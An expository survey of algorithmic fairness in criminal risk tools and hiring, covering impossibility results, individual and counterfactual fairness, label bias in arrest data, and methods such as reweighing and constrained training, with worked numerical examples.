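The identity also takes a simpler form for yes-or-no outcomes than for outcomes on a scale. Elzayn and Goldin give an example in which the outcome can be any number from 0 to 1, and the score shows only whether it is in the upper or lower half. One group makes up 90 percent of the upper half and 10 percent of the lower half, spread evenly within each. People with the same score then have the same average outcome in both groups, and people with the same outcome have the same score, even though the groups' averages differ and the predictions are imperfect. The example is artificial, but it shows that part of the conflict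 comes from reducing behavior to two categories.

### Near-equality

Few employers or courts would insist on exact equality, so in practice it matters how close a tool can come. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can nearly meet their three conditions only if it predicts almost perfectly or the groups have nearly equal base rates. A moderate tolerance, however, can allow much less accurate scores and much larger differences in base rates.

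Smola and Smola give a bound on how closely an algorithm can satisfy both equal selection rates and equal error rates. The gap in selection rates plus the larger of the two gaps in error rates must be at least the gap in base rates multiplied by (1 − FNR − FPR). For COMPAS, the gap in base rates is 12 points and (1 − FNR − FPR) is about 0.28, so the bound is only 3 or 4 points. These two criteria therefore hardly conflict in Broward County, but calibration is much harder to combine with either.

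Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, studied false positive rates, false negative rates and PPV, the three measures at the center of the COMPAS dispute. They counted the combinations of values, in steps of one percentage point, that satisfy Chouldechova's equation in both groups. If the measures must match exactly across groups, such combinations exist only where base rates are equal. When each measure could differ by up to 5 points, they found many combinations with base rates up to 10 points apart, and sometimes up to 20. Near-equality was easier to achieve when base rates were close to 50 percent and when the tool was more accurate.

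They then looked for such combinations in five real datasets, on subjects such as school exams, loans and diabetes. For each outcome and each trait, such as sex or race, a program searched for a list of people to select that kept all three gaps within the tolerance when 30 percent of the list were errors. It failed to find a list of any size in only 3 of 32 cases. One failure was a Ukrainian exam in German, with base rates of 27 percent for rural students and 9 percent for urban ones. The program did find lists for a survey question about travel time, where base rates differed by 21 points between racial groups but were closer to 50 percent.

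This evidence is weaker than it looks because the program knew everyone's outcome. It showed only that a suitable list existed, and Bell and colleagues leave open whether a model could have picked that list in advance. A tolerance in percentage points is also easy to meet when a tool flags few people. With the base rates of the two-group table, suppose a tool flags 90 people in Group A, of whom 60 reoffend, and 38 in Group B, of whom 24 reoffend. All three gaps are 4 points or less, but the false positive rates are 6 and 2 percent, so a person in Group A who does not reoffend is three times as likely to be flagged as one in Group B.

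Still, Bell and colleagues are right that the theorems justify less disparity than people often assume. PATTERN, the federal prison tool, is an example. If Black men had had the same PPV and FNR as white men, Chouldechova's equation would put their false positive rate at about 0.25 instead of 0.41. Unequal base rates would then account for about 6 points of the 22-point gap between Black and white men. PATTERN had a lower PPV and a lower FNR for Black men, so a higher threshold for them would probably have narrowed the gaps in PPV, FNR and false positive rate. This leaves open whether the law permits separate thresholds by race.

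### Different criteria for scores and decisions

The theorems apply to a single output, either a score or a decision. Many tools produce both, so *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) requires the score to be calibrated and the decision to have equal error rates across groups, with the same threshold for everyone. For the score to be calibrated, the reoffending rate in each group must be at or above the threshold among flagged people and below it among unflagged people. These rates can differ between groups.

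With the base rates in the two-group table, a more accurate tool could flag 60 percent of reoffenders and 20 percent of other people in both groups. Among those flagged, 75 percent of Group A and 56 percent of Group B would reoffend. Among those not flagged, 33 percent of Group A and 18 percent of Group B would reoffend. If the tool reports these four percentages as scores, the scores are calibrated, and a threshold of 0.50 flags the same people, so the error rates are equal across the groups.

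The conflict remains in other measures. Flagged people in Group A now have a higher average risk of reoffending than flagged people in Group B, and people in Group A who do not reoffend still have higher average scores than those in Group B. A judge will treat the two groups' non-reoffenders alike on average if shown only the flag, but may not if shown the scores.

The method also works only if the tool is reasonably accurate. At this threshold, it must flag reoffenders at 2.33 or more times the rate it flags other people, but the original tool's ratio in Group A is only 1.5. Reich and Vijaykumar found that COMPAS was accurate enough. Using the Broward County scores and a threshold of 0.54, they removed the racial gap in error rates and kept the scores calibrated. They had to randomize to do this, so two people with the same original score could receive different new ones.

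Calibrated scores also do not ensure equal predictive values in the decisions based on them. Suppose a threshold flags everyone with a score of 0.50 or 0.80. If half of the flagged people in one group score 0.80, 65 percent of that group's flagged people reoffend, compared with 53 percent in a group where only a tenth score 0.80. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) solves this with a separate, partly random rule for each group, which equalizes the groups' reoffending rates among both flagged and unflagged people. The method can pick the rules of this type whose error rates are closest to equal, and these often perform almost as well as the best ones.

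All of these methods assume that base rates are fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) models people who change their behavior in response to the consequences of a classification. In the model, an institution first equalizes error rates and then adjusts the penalty or reward for each group until both groups behave alike. Base rates are then equal, so error rates and predictive values can both match across groups. The drawback is that the same classification may bring different consequences depending on a person's group. Penn and Patty compare this to fines that rise with income and do not recommend any particular use of it. In a criminal court, it could mean harsher penalties for one racial group than another after the same risk rating.

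## Fairness to individuals and causal definitions

A tool can satisfy a group criterion and still treat two nearly identical people differently, because the criterion limits only the totals for each group. Other definitions of fairness apply to individuals. The simplest is blindness, the rule that a model may not use race, sex or any other protected trait.

### Blindness and proxies

Blindness fails when another input is associated with the trait. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an insurer that predicts accidents from the color of people's cars. In an invented version of it, drivers are split evenly between Groups A and B, and half of each group drive aggressively. Aggressive drivers have one accident each and calm drivers have none. Aggressive drivers have owned one more red car than calm ones, and members of Group B have owned one more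 than members of Group A. The insurer knows how many red cars each person has owned, but not how the person drives.

| | Red cars owned | Accidents | Blind prediction | Prediction using group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, Group A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Aggressive, Group A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Calm, Group B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Aggressive, Group B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Half of the people who have owned one red car are aggressive, so the best prediction for them without using group membership is 0.5 accidents. On average, this blind model predicts 0.75 accidents in Group B and 0.25 in Group A, although both groups average 0.5. A model that uses group membership can subtract Group B's extra red car and predict every accident correctly.

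Banning proxies as well is difficult because it is hard to say what counts as one. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out that nearly every common input is at least partly correlated with a protected trait, and that some, such as education in hiring, may be legitimate grounds for a decision.

Blindness also causes errors when the trait helps predict the outcome. In many places women reoffend less often than men with similar records, which is why COMPAS overstated women's risk in Broward County. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women there with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5, and this two-point difference held across the range of scores. A judge who detained everyone above a given score would therefore detain some women while releasing riskier men. Wisconsin avoids this by using separate tools for men and women.

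### Similar people, similar treatment

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed a different rule, now called individual fairness: a tool should treat people similarly if they are similar for the task at hand. Someone first assigns each pair of people x and y a distance d(x, y), from 0 for people whom the task gives no reason to distinguish to 1 for people who are completely different. The tool then gives each person x a set of probabilities M(x) over the possible decisions, and these must satisfy

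D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. For a yes-or-no decision, D can simply be the difference between the two people's chances of a yes. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one is certain to get an interview, the other must have at least a 90 percent chance.

The rule uses probabilities because a sharp threshold can separate people who are almost the same. In PATTERN, one point can separate low risk from medium. If two men on either side of that line were 0.02 apart, their chances of a low-risk rating could differ by at most 2 percentage points, so the chance would have to fall gradually as points rose. A tool can always satisfy the rule by treating everyone alike. To get something more useful, the employer or court states how undesirable each possible decision would be, and a standard optimization method finds the least undesirable probabilities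 that satisfy the rule.

Individual fairness rules out some abuses that equal selection rates allow. An employer could interview equal shares of men and women but choose the best-qualified men and the least-qualified women, perhaps to make women look like poor candidates. That would break the distance rule, because well-qualified women are close to the men who got interviews. But Dwork and colleagues proved that the rule guarantees equal selection rates only when the two groups as a whole are close together under the chosen distance.

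The definition does not specify the distance, so the result depends on who sets it. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organization to propose it, with the public free to debate and revise it. They acknowledged that finding a suitable distance was one of the hardest parts of their approach. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) describes two job applicants with a year of experience each, one with a bachelor's degree and one with a master's. If the distance between them is 0.05, their chances of a job can differ by up to 5 percentage points, and if it is 0.5, by up to 50.

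*Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) reduces this work with a method that requires distances for only a small random sample of pairs. The method guarantees similar treatment for similar subpopulations, but not for every pair of similar individuals. Someone still has to decide what the sampled distances should be.

Views also differ on what the distance should measure. Corbett-Davies and Goel would usually treat people with similar estimated risks alike, using one threshold for everyone. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) compares people as they would be in a world without the group differences judged unjust. Suppose one defendant has three arrests and another has one, and heavier policing explains the two extra arrests. The first approach could treat these defendants as very different if arrests predict rearrest, while the second would treat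 them as equals. The second approach needs a causal account of where the extra arrests came from.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues built such an account into the definition of fairness itself. A score is counterfactually fair if the person would have had the same chance of receiving it as a member of another group. A simple causal diagram for a risk tool might be

Race → Neighborhood → Arrest record → Score

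where each arrow means that the first thing affects the second. A person's conduct also affects the arrest record, and in this diagram race does not affect conduct. As before, A is the person's group and R the score. X stands for the other recorded facts, and R with the subscript A←b is the score the person would receive if their group were b. The definition requires

P(R<sub>A←a</sub> = r | X = x, A = a) = P(R<sub>A←b</sub> = r | X = x, A = a)

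for every score r and every other group b.

Checking this for one person takes three steps. Suppose a Black defendant with three arrests lives in a heavily policed neighborhood, and that heavy policing adds two arrests to a person's record. The analyst first infers that the defendant's conduct accounts for one arrest. The analyst then changes the defendant's race to white in the model, assuming that this moves the defendant to a lightly policed neighborhood. Finally, the analyst recomputes the arrest record, which falls to one. A tool that scores people by their arrests would now give a lower score, so it fails even if it doesn't use race as an input. A tool that scored the inferred conduct would pass.

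Race may affect almost everything in a person's file, so developers usually have to infer background causes in this way. Kusner and colleagues tried it on a survey of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from college grades and admission test scores. One version subtracted the average effects of race and sex from each student's results and used what was left. Its typical error was 0.918, compared with 0.894 for a model blind to race and sex and 0.873 for a model that used everything. The loss of accuracy was modest, but the researchers assumed a particular causal model when they checked which predictions were fair.

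Data alone cannot confirm such a model. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that counterfactual fairness was in effect the same as equal selection rates. Silva, one of the definition's inventors, replied in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that the two differ. For example, a college that admits the top tenth of applicants from each race has equal selection rates, but its policy is counterfactually fair only if a Black applicant who ranks in the top tenth of Black applicants would also have ranked in the top tenth of white applicants if white. Nobody can observe the same applicant as both Black and white, so many answers fit the same data. Silva favors more work on ranges of possible answers, an approach that *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*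 (2025) applies to COMPAS.

The basic definition treats every effect of race or sex as unfair. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) removes only the effects along paths someone has judged unfair. The usual example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants got in. The gap vanished when applicants were compared within departments, because women had applied more often to the competitive ones. Someone who considers choice of department a fair path would look only for an effect of sex that doesn't pass through it. The developer of a risk tool might block the path that runs through policing but allow the one that runs through local unemployment and its effect on conduct. The developer would then have to estimate how much each path added to a person's record and give a moral argument for treating the paths differently.

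### Whether race can change alone

All these causal definitions depend on what would have happened if a person's race or sex had been different. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this question is confused. An analyst who uses a causal diagram assumes that one part can change while the other relationships stay the same. They compare treating sex this way to treating Catholicism as a cause of attending Mass and believing in papal infallibility, when those practices and beliefs are part of what Catholicism is. If all Catholics went to a temple on Saturdays instead, the word "Catholic" would mean something else. Similarly, they argue, the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in society, so it is a mistake to draw sex as a separate cause of the choice of department. By the same reasoning, living in a heavily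 policed neighborhood may be part of what race means in a segregated city.

*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that even analysts who accept the question must decide which alternative world to compare with the real one. For example, they must decide whether the Black defendant's white counterpart would have had the same family income and gone to the same school.

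Kusner and colleagues answer that "changing race" is shorthand for more specific changes, each of which may be possible even if making them all at once is not. For instance, researchers can change the name on a job application and so change the race that a recruiter perceives. This answer works well for decisions that depend on perception, but less well for a risk score computed from a record that housing and policing have shaped over many years.

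In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) accept that other attributes make up race but deny that this stops race from being a cause. Their example is a bird trained to peck at anything red. An object can't change from red to blue without changing its exact shade, but it still makes sense to say that redness causes the pecking, because every shade of red has the same effect. Race could be a cause in the same sense, and a change of race would consist of changes in ancestry, appearance and social position. This answers the claim that it is meaningless to ask whether race caused a decision. Much of the disagreement remains, however, because the analyst must state which attributes make up race, and different lists can lead to different verdicts about the same decision.

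### Policies that every stakeholder could improve on

Causal definitions of fairness can lead to worse results even when the causal model is correct. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) consider a college that can admit a fixed share of its applicants. Its stakeholders all want more graduates but differ in how much they value admitting more students from an underrepresented group. For almost every possible distribution of applicants, if a policy satisfies counterfactual fairness, path-specific fairness or a causal version of equal error rates, the college could choose another policy that all the stakeholders would prefer. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, the alternative policies produced both more graduates and more diversity.

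When the college in the simulation knows only race and test scores, it must admit students by lottery to satisfy counterfactual fairness. If the applicant with the highest chance of admission has a 60 percent chance, that must equal the average chance of the applicant's possible counterparts in the other racial group. Nobody's chance exceeds 60 percent, so the average can be 60 percent only if every counterpart's chance is exactly that. If the counterpart could have had any test score, everyone in the other group must have a 60 percent chance. Everyone in the first group has counterparts there, so their chances must be 60 percent too. If the college also knew applicants' ages, which race does not affect, it could select by age but still not by test score.

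This proof assumes that a change of race would affect applicants' scores in varied and partly random ways. If the change moved everyone's score by the same number of points, the college could admit by score, using thresholds for each race that differ by that number. The subtraction method that Kusner and colleagues used on law students assumes a uniform effect of this kind, so it does not lead to a lottery. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider such effects unlikely in practice.

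Silva also objects that counterfactual fairness was meant to constrain predictions, and that a college can pursue diversity or other aims when it turns predictions into decisions. That is a reasonable way to use the definition, but it gives up the guarantee that the decisions will be counterfactually fair. The theorem also covers only stakeholders who care about who gets in and who graduates. The policies that these stakeholders would prefer generally use a different threshold for each race, which the law may not allow, and someone who thinks race should never influence admission might prefer the constrained policy. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for ordinary equal error rates, so the problem is not specific to causal definitions.

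A fair prediction also may not help the person who receives it. If a bank lends to a business owner whose customers are prejudiced, the business might fail because of their prejudice. Silva suggests that governments or charities could share that risk instead of leaving it all to the borrower.

### Race and time to rearrest

Researchers can also apply causal reasoning to a tool already in use. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* examines whether COMPAS scores fully account for racial differences in how soon people are rearrested. Its causal diagram links race, the COMPAS risk level, the time to rearrest and the person's circumstances, such as housing and work. The data do not record these circumstances. The diagram assumes that race itself does not make anyone reoffend sooner when the risk level and circumstances are held fixed. If circumstances had no direct effect either, Black and white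 defendants with the same risk level would be rearrested at the same pace.

The researchers followed 8,690 Black and white defendants in ProPublica's files from their first release until a new arrest, a return to custody for another reason or the end of the records. The method counts each person only for as long as the records cover them, which avoids the follow-up mistake Barenstein found. For each day with a rearrest, the test compares the number of white defendants rearrested with the number expected if race made no difference. It adds up these differences over time and finds when the total is most unusual. The researchers then shuffled the race labels 2,000 times to see how often chance alone produced a result as extreme.

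In the low-risk group, police rearrested 23 percent of Black defendants and 17 percent of white defendants. The gap became statistically detectable after 270 days, although it may have begun earlier, when there were too few rearrests to detect it. It remained when the researchers compared people with identical scores. After they adjusted for other recorded characteristics, low-risk Black defendants had a rearrest rate 25 percent higher than low-risk white defendants, with a margin of error from 9 to 43 percent. They found no significant gap at medium or high risk, but the high-risk group included only 396 white defendants, so they could have missed a moderate gap there.

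The study suggests unequal access to housing, jobs and support as an explanation, and also mentions differences in policing. The evidence that the scores miss something is strong, but the data cannot show what it is. The diagram points to circumstances partly because it excludes a direct effect of race by assumption.

The finding also complicates the case against blindness to protected traits. Using sex would lower women's scores to match their rearrest rates, but using race in the same way would raise the scores of low-risk Black defendants. Counterfactual fairness would forbid that increase. Corbett-Davies and Goel, who defend using protected traits to improve accuracy, warn that arrest data can overstate the risk posed by minorities. Whether the higher scores would be more accurate depends on how many of the extra rearrests reflect more crime rather than more policing.

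## What the outcome label measures

Equal error rates, equal positive predictive value and calibration all compare a tool's output with an outcome label, so errors in the label affect all three. For most risk tools, the label is an arrest. If police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same conduct, a tool can meet one of these criteria when it is measured against arrests but fail it when measured against offenses. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls this problem label bias and warns that models trained on such labels reproduce it. The equal selection rates criterion avoids the problem, but only because it ignores outcomes.

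*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* argues that COMPAS scores are unbiased as a measure of rearrest but biased as a measure of reoffending. Flores and colleagues found that the scores were roughly calibrated, which supports the first claim. The second is harder to check because nobody has a complete record of offenses.

### From offense to record

An offense leads to an arrest only if someone reports it or an officer discovers it, and the police then identify a suspect. A conviction also requires a prosecutor to bring charges and win the case or obtain a guilty plea. Many offenses lead to neither. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang et al., 2021) cites a national survey suggesting that the police heard about only two in five violent victimizations in 2019.

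These losses distort comparisons between groups when they are uneven, as they are for offenses that police find by looking for them. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) cites two studies that measured conduct separately from enforcement. One used surveys and direct observation to estimate who was delivering drugs in Seattle. It found that the arrest rate was higher for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did, because police concentrated on certain areas. The other measured speeding from mobile phone movement and found that ticketing differed between neighborhoods with the same amount of speeding.

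Officials can send people back to prison for breaking the rules of their supervision, even without a new offense. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) describes a study of a reform that sharply reduced prison terms for such violations by people on probation. The racial gap in incarceration nearly disappeared, while the gap in reoffending did not grow significantly. This suggests that the violations were a weaker sign of risk for Black people. PATTERN's label counts returns to federal custody as well as new arrests, so it may include some such violations.

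### A score that fits arrests but not offenses

Suppose that 400 of every 1,000 people in each of two groups reoffend. A tool gives everyone a score of 0.40 or 0.15 and flags people who score 0.40. Police patrol Group A's neighborhoods more heavily and arrest 75 percent of its reoffenders, compared with 50 percent of Group B's. They arrest only people who have reoffended, and within each group they are equally likely to arrest reoffenders with either score.

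| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 400 | 400 |
| Rearrested | 300 | 200 |
| Flagged (score 0.40) | 600 | 200 |
| Rearrested, among flagged | 240 (40%) | 80 (40%) |
| Reoffend, among flagged | 320 (53%) | 160 (80%) |
| Not flagged (score 0.15) | 400 | 800 |
| Rearrested, among unflagged | 60 (15%) | 120 (15%) |
| Reoffend, among unflagged | 80 (20%) | 240 (30%) |

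The scores match the rearrest rates exactly in both groups, so they are calibrated within groups. But they average 0.30 in Group A and 0.20 in Group B, which overstates Group A's offending relative to Group B's. An auditor with only arrest records would see false positive rates of 51 and 15 percent and might attribute much of the gap to unequal base rates. Both groups actually offend at the same rate, so the theorems would not rule out a tool trained on offenses that meets all the group criteria at once.

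Adding more information can make this problem worse. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues consider two people with the same number of past arrests, only one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. That person has probably committed fewer offenses. If the neighborhood has little effect on conduct, that person is also less likely to offend again, but may still be more likely to be rearrested. In that case, a model trained on arrests would raise the person's risk score for living there, when it should lower it.

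They prove a general version of this result. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the recorded one, X the inputs a model already uses and Z a possible new input. If the model's prediction is linear in Z, leaving Z out improves predictions of Y whenever

sign Cov(Y, Z | X) = −sign Cov(Y′, Z | X).

Among people with the same X, the new input's correlations with the true outcome, Y, and the recorded outcome, Y′, have opposite signs. A developer can estimate the correlation with Y′ from data but usually has to make an assumption about the correlation with Y.

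Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county, using simulated offenses because they could not observe real ones. Whether adding neighborhood as an input helped depended on how they assumed it affected offending. Their medical example is more persuasive because it includes a direct measure of health as well as the usual label, medical spending. They trained two models to predict spending, using synthetic data based on real patient records. At every program size, the model with fewer inputs found more of the patients with serious health needs and selected more Black patients.

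### Violent arrests and convictions

Some researchers argue that arrests for violence are a much better label. Officers have less discretion over violent crimes than over minor ones, and the racial makeup of people arrested for violence roughly matches that of the offenders victims describe in surveys. Fogliato and colleagues tested this argument on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded from 2007 to 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white. The table gives the share of incidents that led to an arrest.

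| Offense | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

Arrest rates were higher for white offenders in every category, the opposite of the pattern for drug deliveries in Seattle. Much of the difference came from where the incidents happened. In Memphis, 26 percent of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89 percent of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54 percent led to an arrest, and 57 percent of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates.

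Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into solving violence against Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. They cannot separate these explanations with their data. When they adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, the estimated effect of the offender's race changed size and sometimes direction depending on which incidents they included. The data also leave out unreported crimes and rely on descriptions of offenders that may be wrong.

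The argument for using violent arrests as the label is therefore partly right. In these data, violent arrests do not overstate Black offending relative to white offending, and in the aggregate they understate it. But they measure violence unevenly across places and types of offense. A tool trained on arrests across Tennessee would tend to underestimate the risk of violence in Memphis, and a tool that predicts any violent arrest would underestimate the risk from people likely to commit rape compared with those likely to commit assault. Equalizing groups' error rates on such a label could widen the gap in their error rates for actual offenses.

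Using convictions instead of arrests excludes arrests that did not hold up in court, but it still misses offenses that never led to an arrest, and it adds the effects of prosecutors' decisions. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) found in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* that Black defendants in New York City were more likely to have a prior felony conviction than white defendants who were equally likely to miss court or be rearrested before trial. Biased policing or prosecution could explain this, but so could past offenses that are weak predictors of behavior before trial.

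### Outcomes missing for detained defendants

Even when the recorded outcome labels are accurate, detained defendants and rejected applicants have none, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Judges tend to release people who seem safe, sometimes for reasons that do not appear in the file, so a model trained only on released defendants may make inaccurate predictions about detained ones. Analysts can fill in the missing outcomes, but *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that every way to do this depends on unverifiable assumptions.

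Arnold, Dobbie and Hull solve this problem by comparing judges who release different shares of defendants. New York City rotates judges through bail hearings, so among defendants arrested at the same time and place, chance largely determines who gets a lenient judge. If one judge released everyone, the share of that judge's defendants who missed court or were rearrested would be a good estimate of the share for all defendants. No judge does this, but some release 85 percent or more. They plot the misconduct rate among the people each judge released against that judge's release rate, then extend the trend to a release rate of 100 percent, separately for Black and white defendants.

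They applied the method to 595,186 cases from 2008 to 2013, heard by 268 judges. They estimated that 34.6 percent of white defendants and 43.6 percent of Black defendants would miss court or be rearrested if released. They used these estimates to compare white and Black defendants with the same "misconduct potential", meaning defendants who would behave the same way if released. Judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants whose cases came up in the same court at the same time. Among defendants with the same misconduct potential, the gap was 4.2 points, or 62 percent of the original gap.

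Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, used the same cases to study an algorithm that did not use race. They set its threshold so that it would release 73 percent of defendants, as the judges had. It recommended release for white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, meaning missing court or being rearrested if released. Of all white defendants, 34.6 percent would commit misconduct, and 22.6 percent would commit misconduct and be released by the algorithm, so it would release 65 percent (0.226/0.346) of the white defendants who would commit misconduct. The same calculation gives 49 percent (0.213/0.436) for Black defendants. Among defendants who would not commit misconduct, the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. The algorithm's racial gap thus came mostly from greater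 leniency toward white defendants who would commit misconduct.

Selective labels had little effect on this measurement. Using only released defendants would have lowered the estimate by 1.2 points. The effect could be larger in places that detain more people, because more outcomes would be missing.

In a 2024 study by Arnold and colleagues, a conventional model trained on released defendants gave Black defendants scores 2.5 points higher than white defendants with the same misconduct potential. Correcting for the missing outcomes of detained defendants cut the model's mean squared error by about 12.5 percent but barely changed the racial gap. To remove the gap, Arnold and colleagues subtracted from each input the average racial difference among people with the same misconduct potential. The error was still 12.1 percent below that of the conventional model. However, the adjustment uses race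 explicitly, and its legal status is unclear.

These estimates depend on the trend continuing beyond the most lenient judges. The method corrects for missing outcomes but not for biased ones. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that heavier policing of Black neighborhoods could explain some of the difference in misconduct potential. Missed court dates depend less on where police patrol, and the finding about judges held under other definitions of misconduct.

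### Labels in hiring

Employers training a screening model cannot observe whether an applicant is "a good hire", so they choose a substitute. The simplest is the company's past hiring decisions. These cover both rejected and successful applicants, but they record recruiters' preferences rather than job performance. In experiments with matched applications, employers contacted Black applicants less often than otherwise identical white applicants. Fabris and colleagues add that recruiters may favor prestigious universities and extracurricular activities associated with wealth. A model trained on past hiring decisions can learn the same preferences.

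Performance ratings are closer to what an employer wants to know, but they exist only for people the company hired. They can also take years to collect, as Rad Niazadeh explains in a video from the University of Chicago Booth School of Business. Supervisors' stereotypes can lower the ratings of women and Black employees. Personal relationships with managers can also affect ratings, which disadvantages employees if few managers share their background. Some employers use length of employment instead, but this reflects earlier decisions about whom to dismiss. It may also depend on how easily workers can commute, which housing discrimination has affected.

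Other screens look for applicants who resemble current employees. This requires no measure of performance if the company treats everyone on its staff as a good example. But if men hold most of the jobs, the model may learn to favor traits that are common among men and irrelevant to the work. Applicants hired on its recommendation may then become examples for the next model.

Amazon's abandoned résumé tool carried over bias from earlier hiring. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* cites a 2018 Reuters report that the tool penalized applicants from women's colleges. The name of a college can reveal an applicant's sex even if the model has no input for sex. St. George's Medical School had a similar problem with an admissions algorithm trained on its own past decisions. The algorithm learned to screen out women and racial minorities, and the school withdrew it.

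Checking a model against its own label will not reveal this kind of problem. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* proposes testing whether a model predicts an acceptable outcome better than one it should not be predicting, such as race. One test used a model trained to predict law students' first-year grades from their admission test scores and college grades. The model scored a student with above-median grades higher than one without 63 percent of the time, but it scored a white student higher than a nonwhite student 89 percent of the time. The model passed the test for sex but failed it for race, as did a version designed to hide race.

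The test also did not show that COMPAS predicts rearrest better than it predicts being under 25. Rearrested defendants scored higher than those who were not rearrested in 70 percent of pairs, and defendants under 25 scored higher than older ones in 69 percent. A failed test is inconclusive, so this does not prove that COMPAS merely measures youth. The paper recommends that developers whose tool fails the test reconsider the label and whether to make the prediction at all.

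## How fairness constraints are built into a model

A developer can enforce a fairness criterion by changing the training data, the calculation that fits the model, or the finished model's output. The choice affects how closely the tool meets the criterion and determines whether its users have to know each defendant's or applicant's group.

### Changing the data before training

In 2012 the computer scientists Kamiran and Calders published a method called reweighing. It leaves every record as it is but makes some count more than others, so that the outcome is no longer associated with group in the training data. A person in group a with outcome y gets the weight

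w(a, y) = P(A = a) × P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y).

This is the number of such people there would be if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by the actual number. In the two-group table, 800 of the 2,000 people reoffend, so each group of 1,000 would have 400 reoffenders if reoffending were unrelated to group.

| | Actual number | Number if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, reoffended | 500 | 400 | 0.80 |
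| Group A, did not | 500 | 600 | 1.20 |
| Group B, reoffended | 300 | 400 | 1.33 |
| Group B, did not | 700 | 600 | 0.86 |

The developer then trains an ordinary model on the weighted records, in which both groups have a base rate of 40 percent. But the weights do not change the inputs. If people in Group A have longer arrest records than people in Group B with the same outcome, a model that relies on arrest records will still tend to score Group A higher. In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018), Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues tried reweighing on four datasets, including the COMPAS file, and found that it often left a substantial gap in selection rates.

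Kamiran and Calders also proposed changing the outcome labels. The developer trains a model, looks for people whose scores are close to the threshold, and switches enough of their labels to equalize the base rates. The final model then learns from some records that the developer knows are false. Equalizing the rates in the table would mean relabeling 100 of Group A's reoffenders as non-reoffenders and 100 of Group B's non-reoffenders as reoffenders.

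Other methods change the inputs. In *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, Lin and Booth (2026) subtract from each input the part that group membership predicts. If Group A averages four prior arrests per person and Group B averages two, someone with five arrests gets a value of 1 in Group A and 3 in Group B. This removes differences in averages, but the groups can still differ in other ways, such as how widely arrest counts vary within each group. Lin and Booth designed their version for data that do not record the protected trait. It sorts people into clusters with similar inputs and treats the clusters as the groups. A developer with no data on race cannot check whether the clusters match racial groups.

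### Limiting the gap during training

Ordinary training looks for the model h with the lowest error. Constrained training looks for the lowest error among models that keep a gap between groups within a tolerance ε:

minimize error(h) subject to gap(h) ≤ ε.

The gap might be the difference in false positive rates, and ε might be 0.05. The standard way to solve such a problem is to form a Lagrangian, which charges a price λ for any gap beyond the tolerance:

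L(h, λ) = error(h) + λ × (gap(h) − ε).

When λ, the weight on the gap, is 0, this is ordinary training. When λ is 0.5, narrowing the gap by 10 percentage points justifies up to 5 more errors per 100 people. The developer needs the smallest λ that brings the gap within the tolerance.

A gap in false positive rates is hard to minimize directly because it changes in jumps as people cross the threshold. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this problem by reducing the task to a series of ordinary training runs that penalize some mistakes more than others.

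1. Set a starting price for exceeding the limit in either direction, and convert these prices into costs for wrongly flagging people in each group.
2. Train a model that minimizes the total cost of its mistakes.
3. Measure the gap. If it exceeds the tolerance, raise the price on that side, and otherwise lower it.
4. Repeat until changing the prices or the mix of models trained so far would barely improve the result.
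5. For each new person, pick one of the trained models at random and use its prediction.

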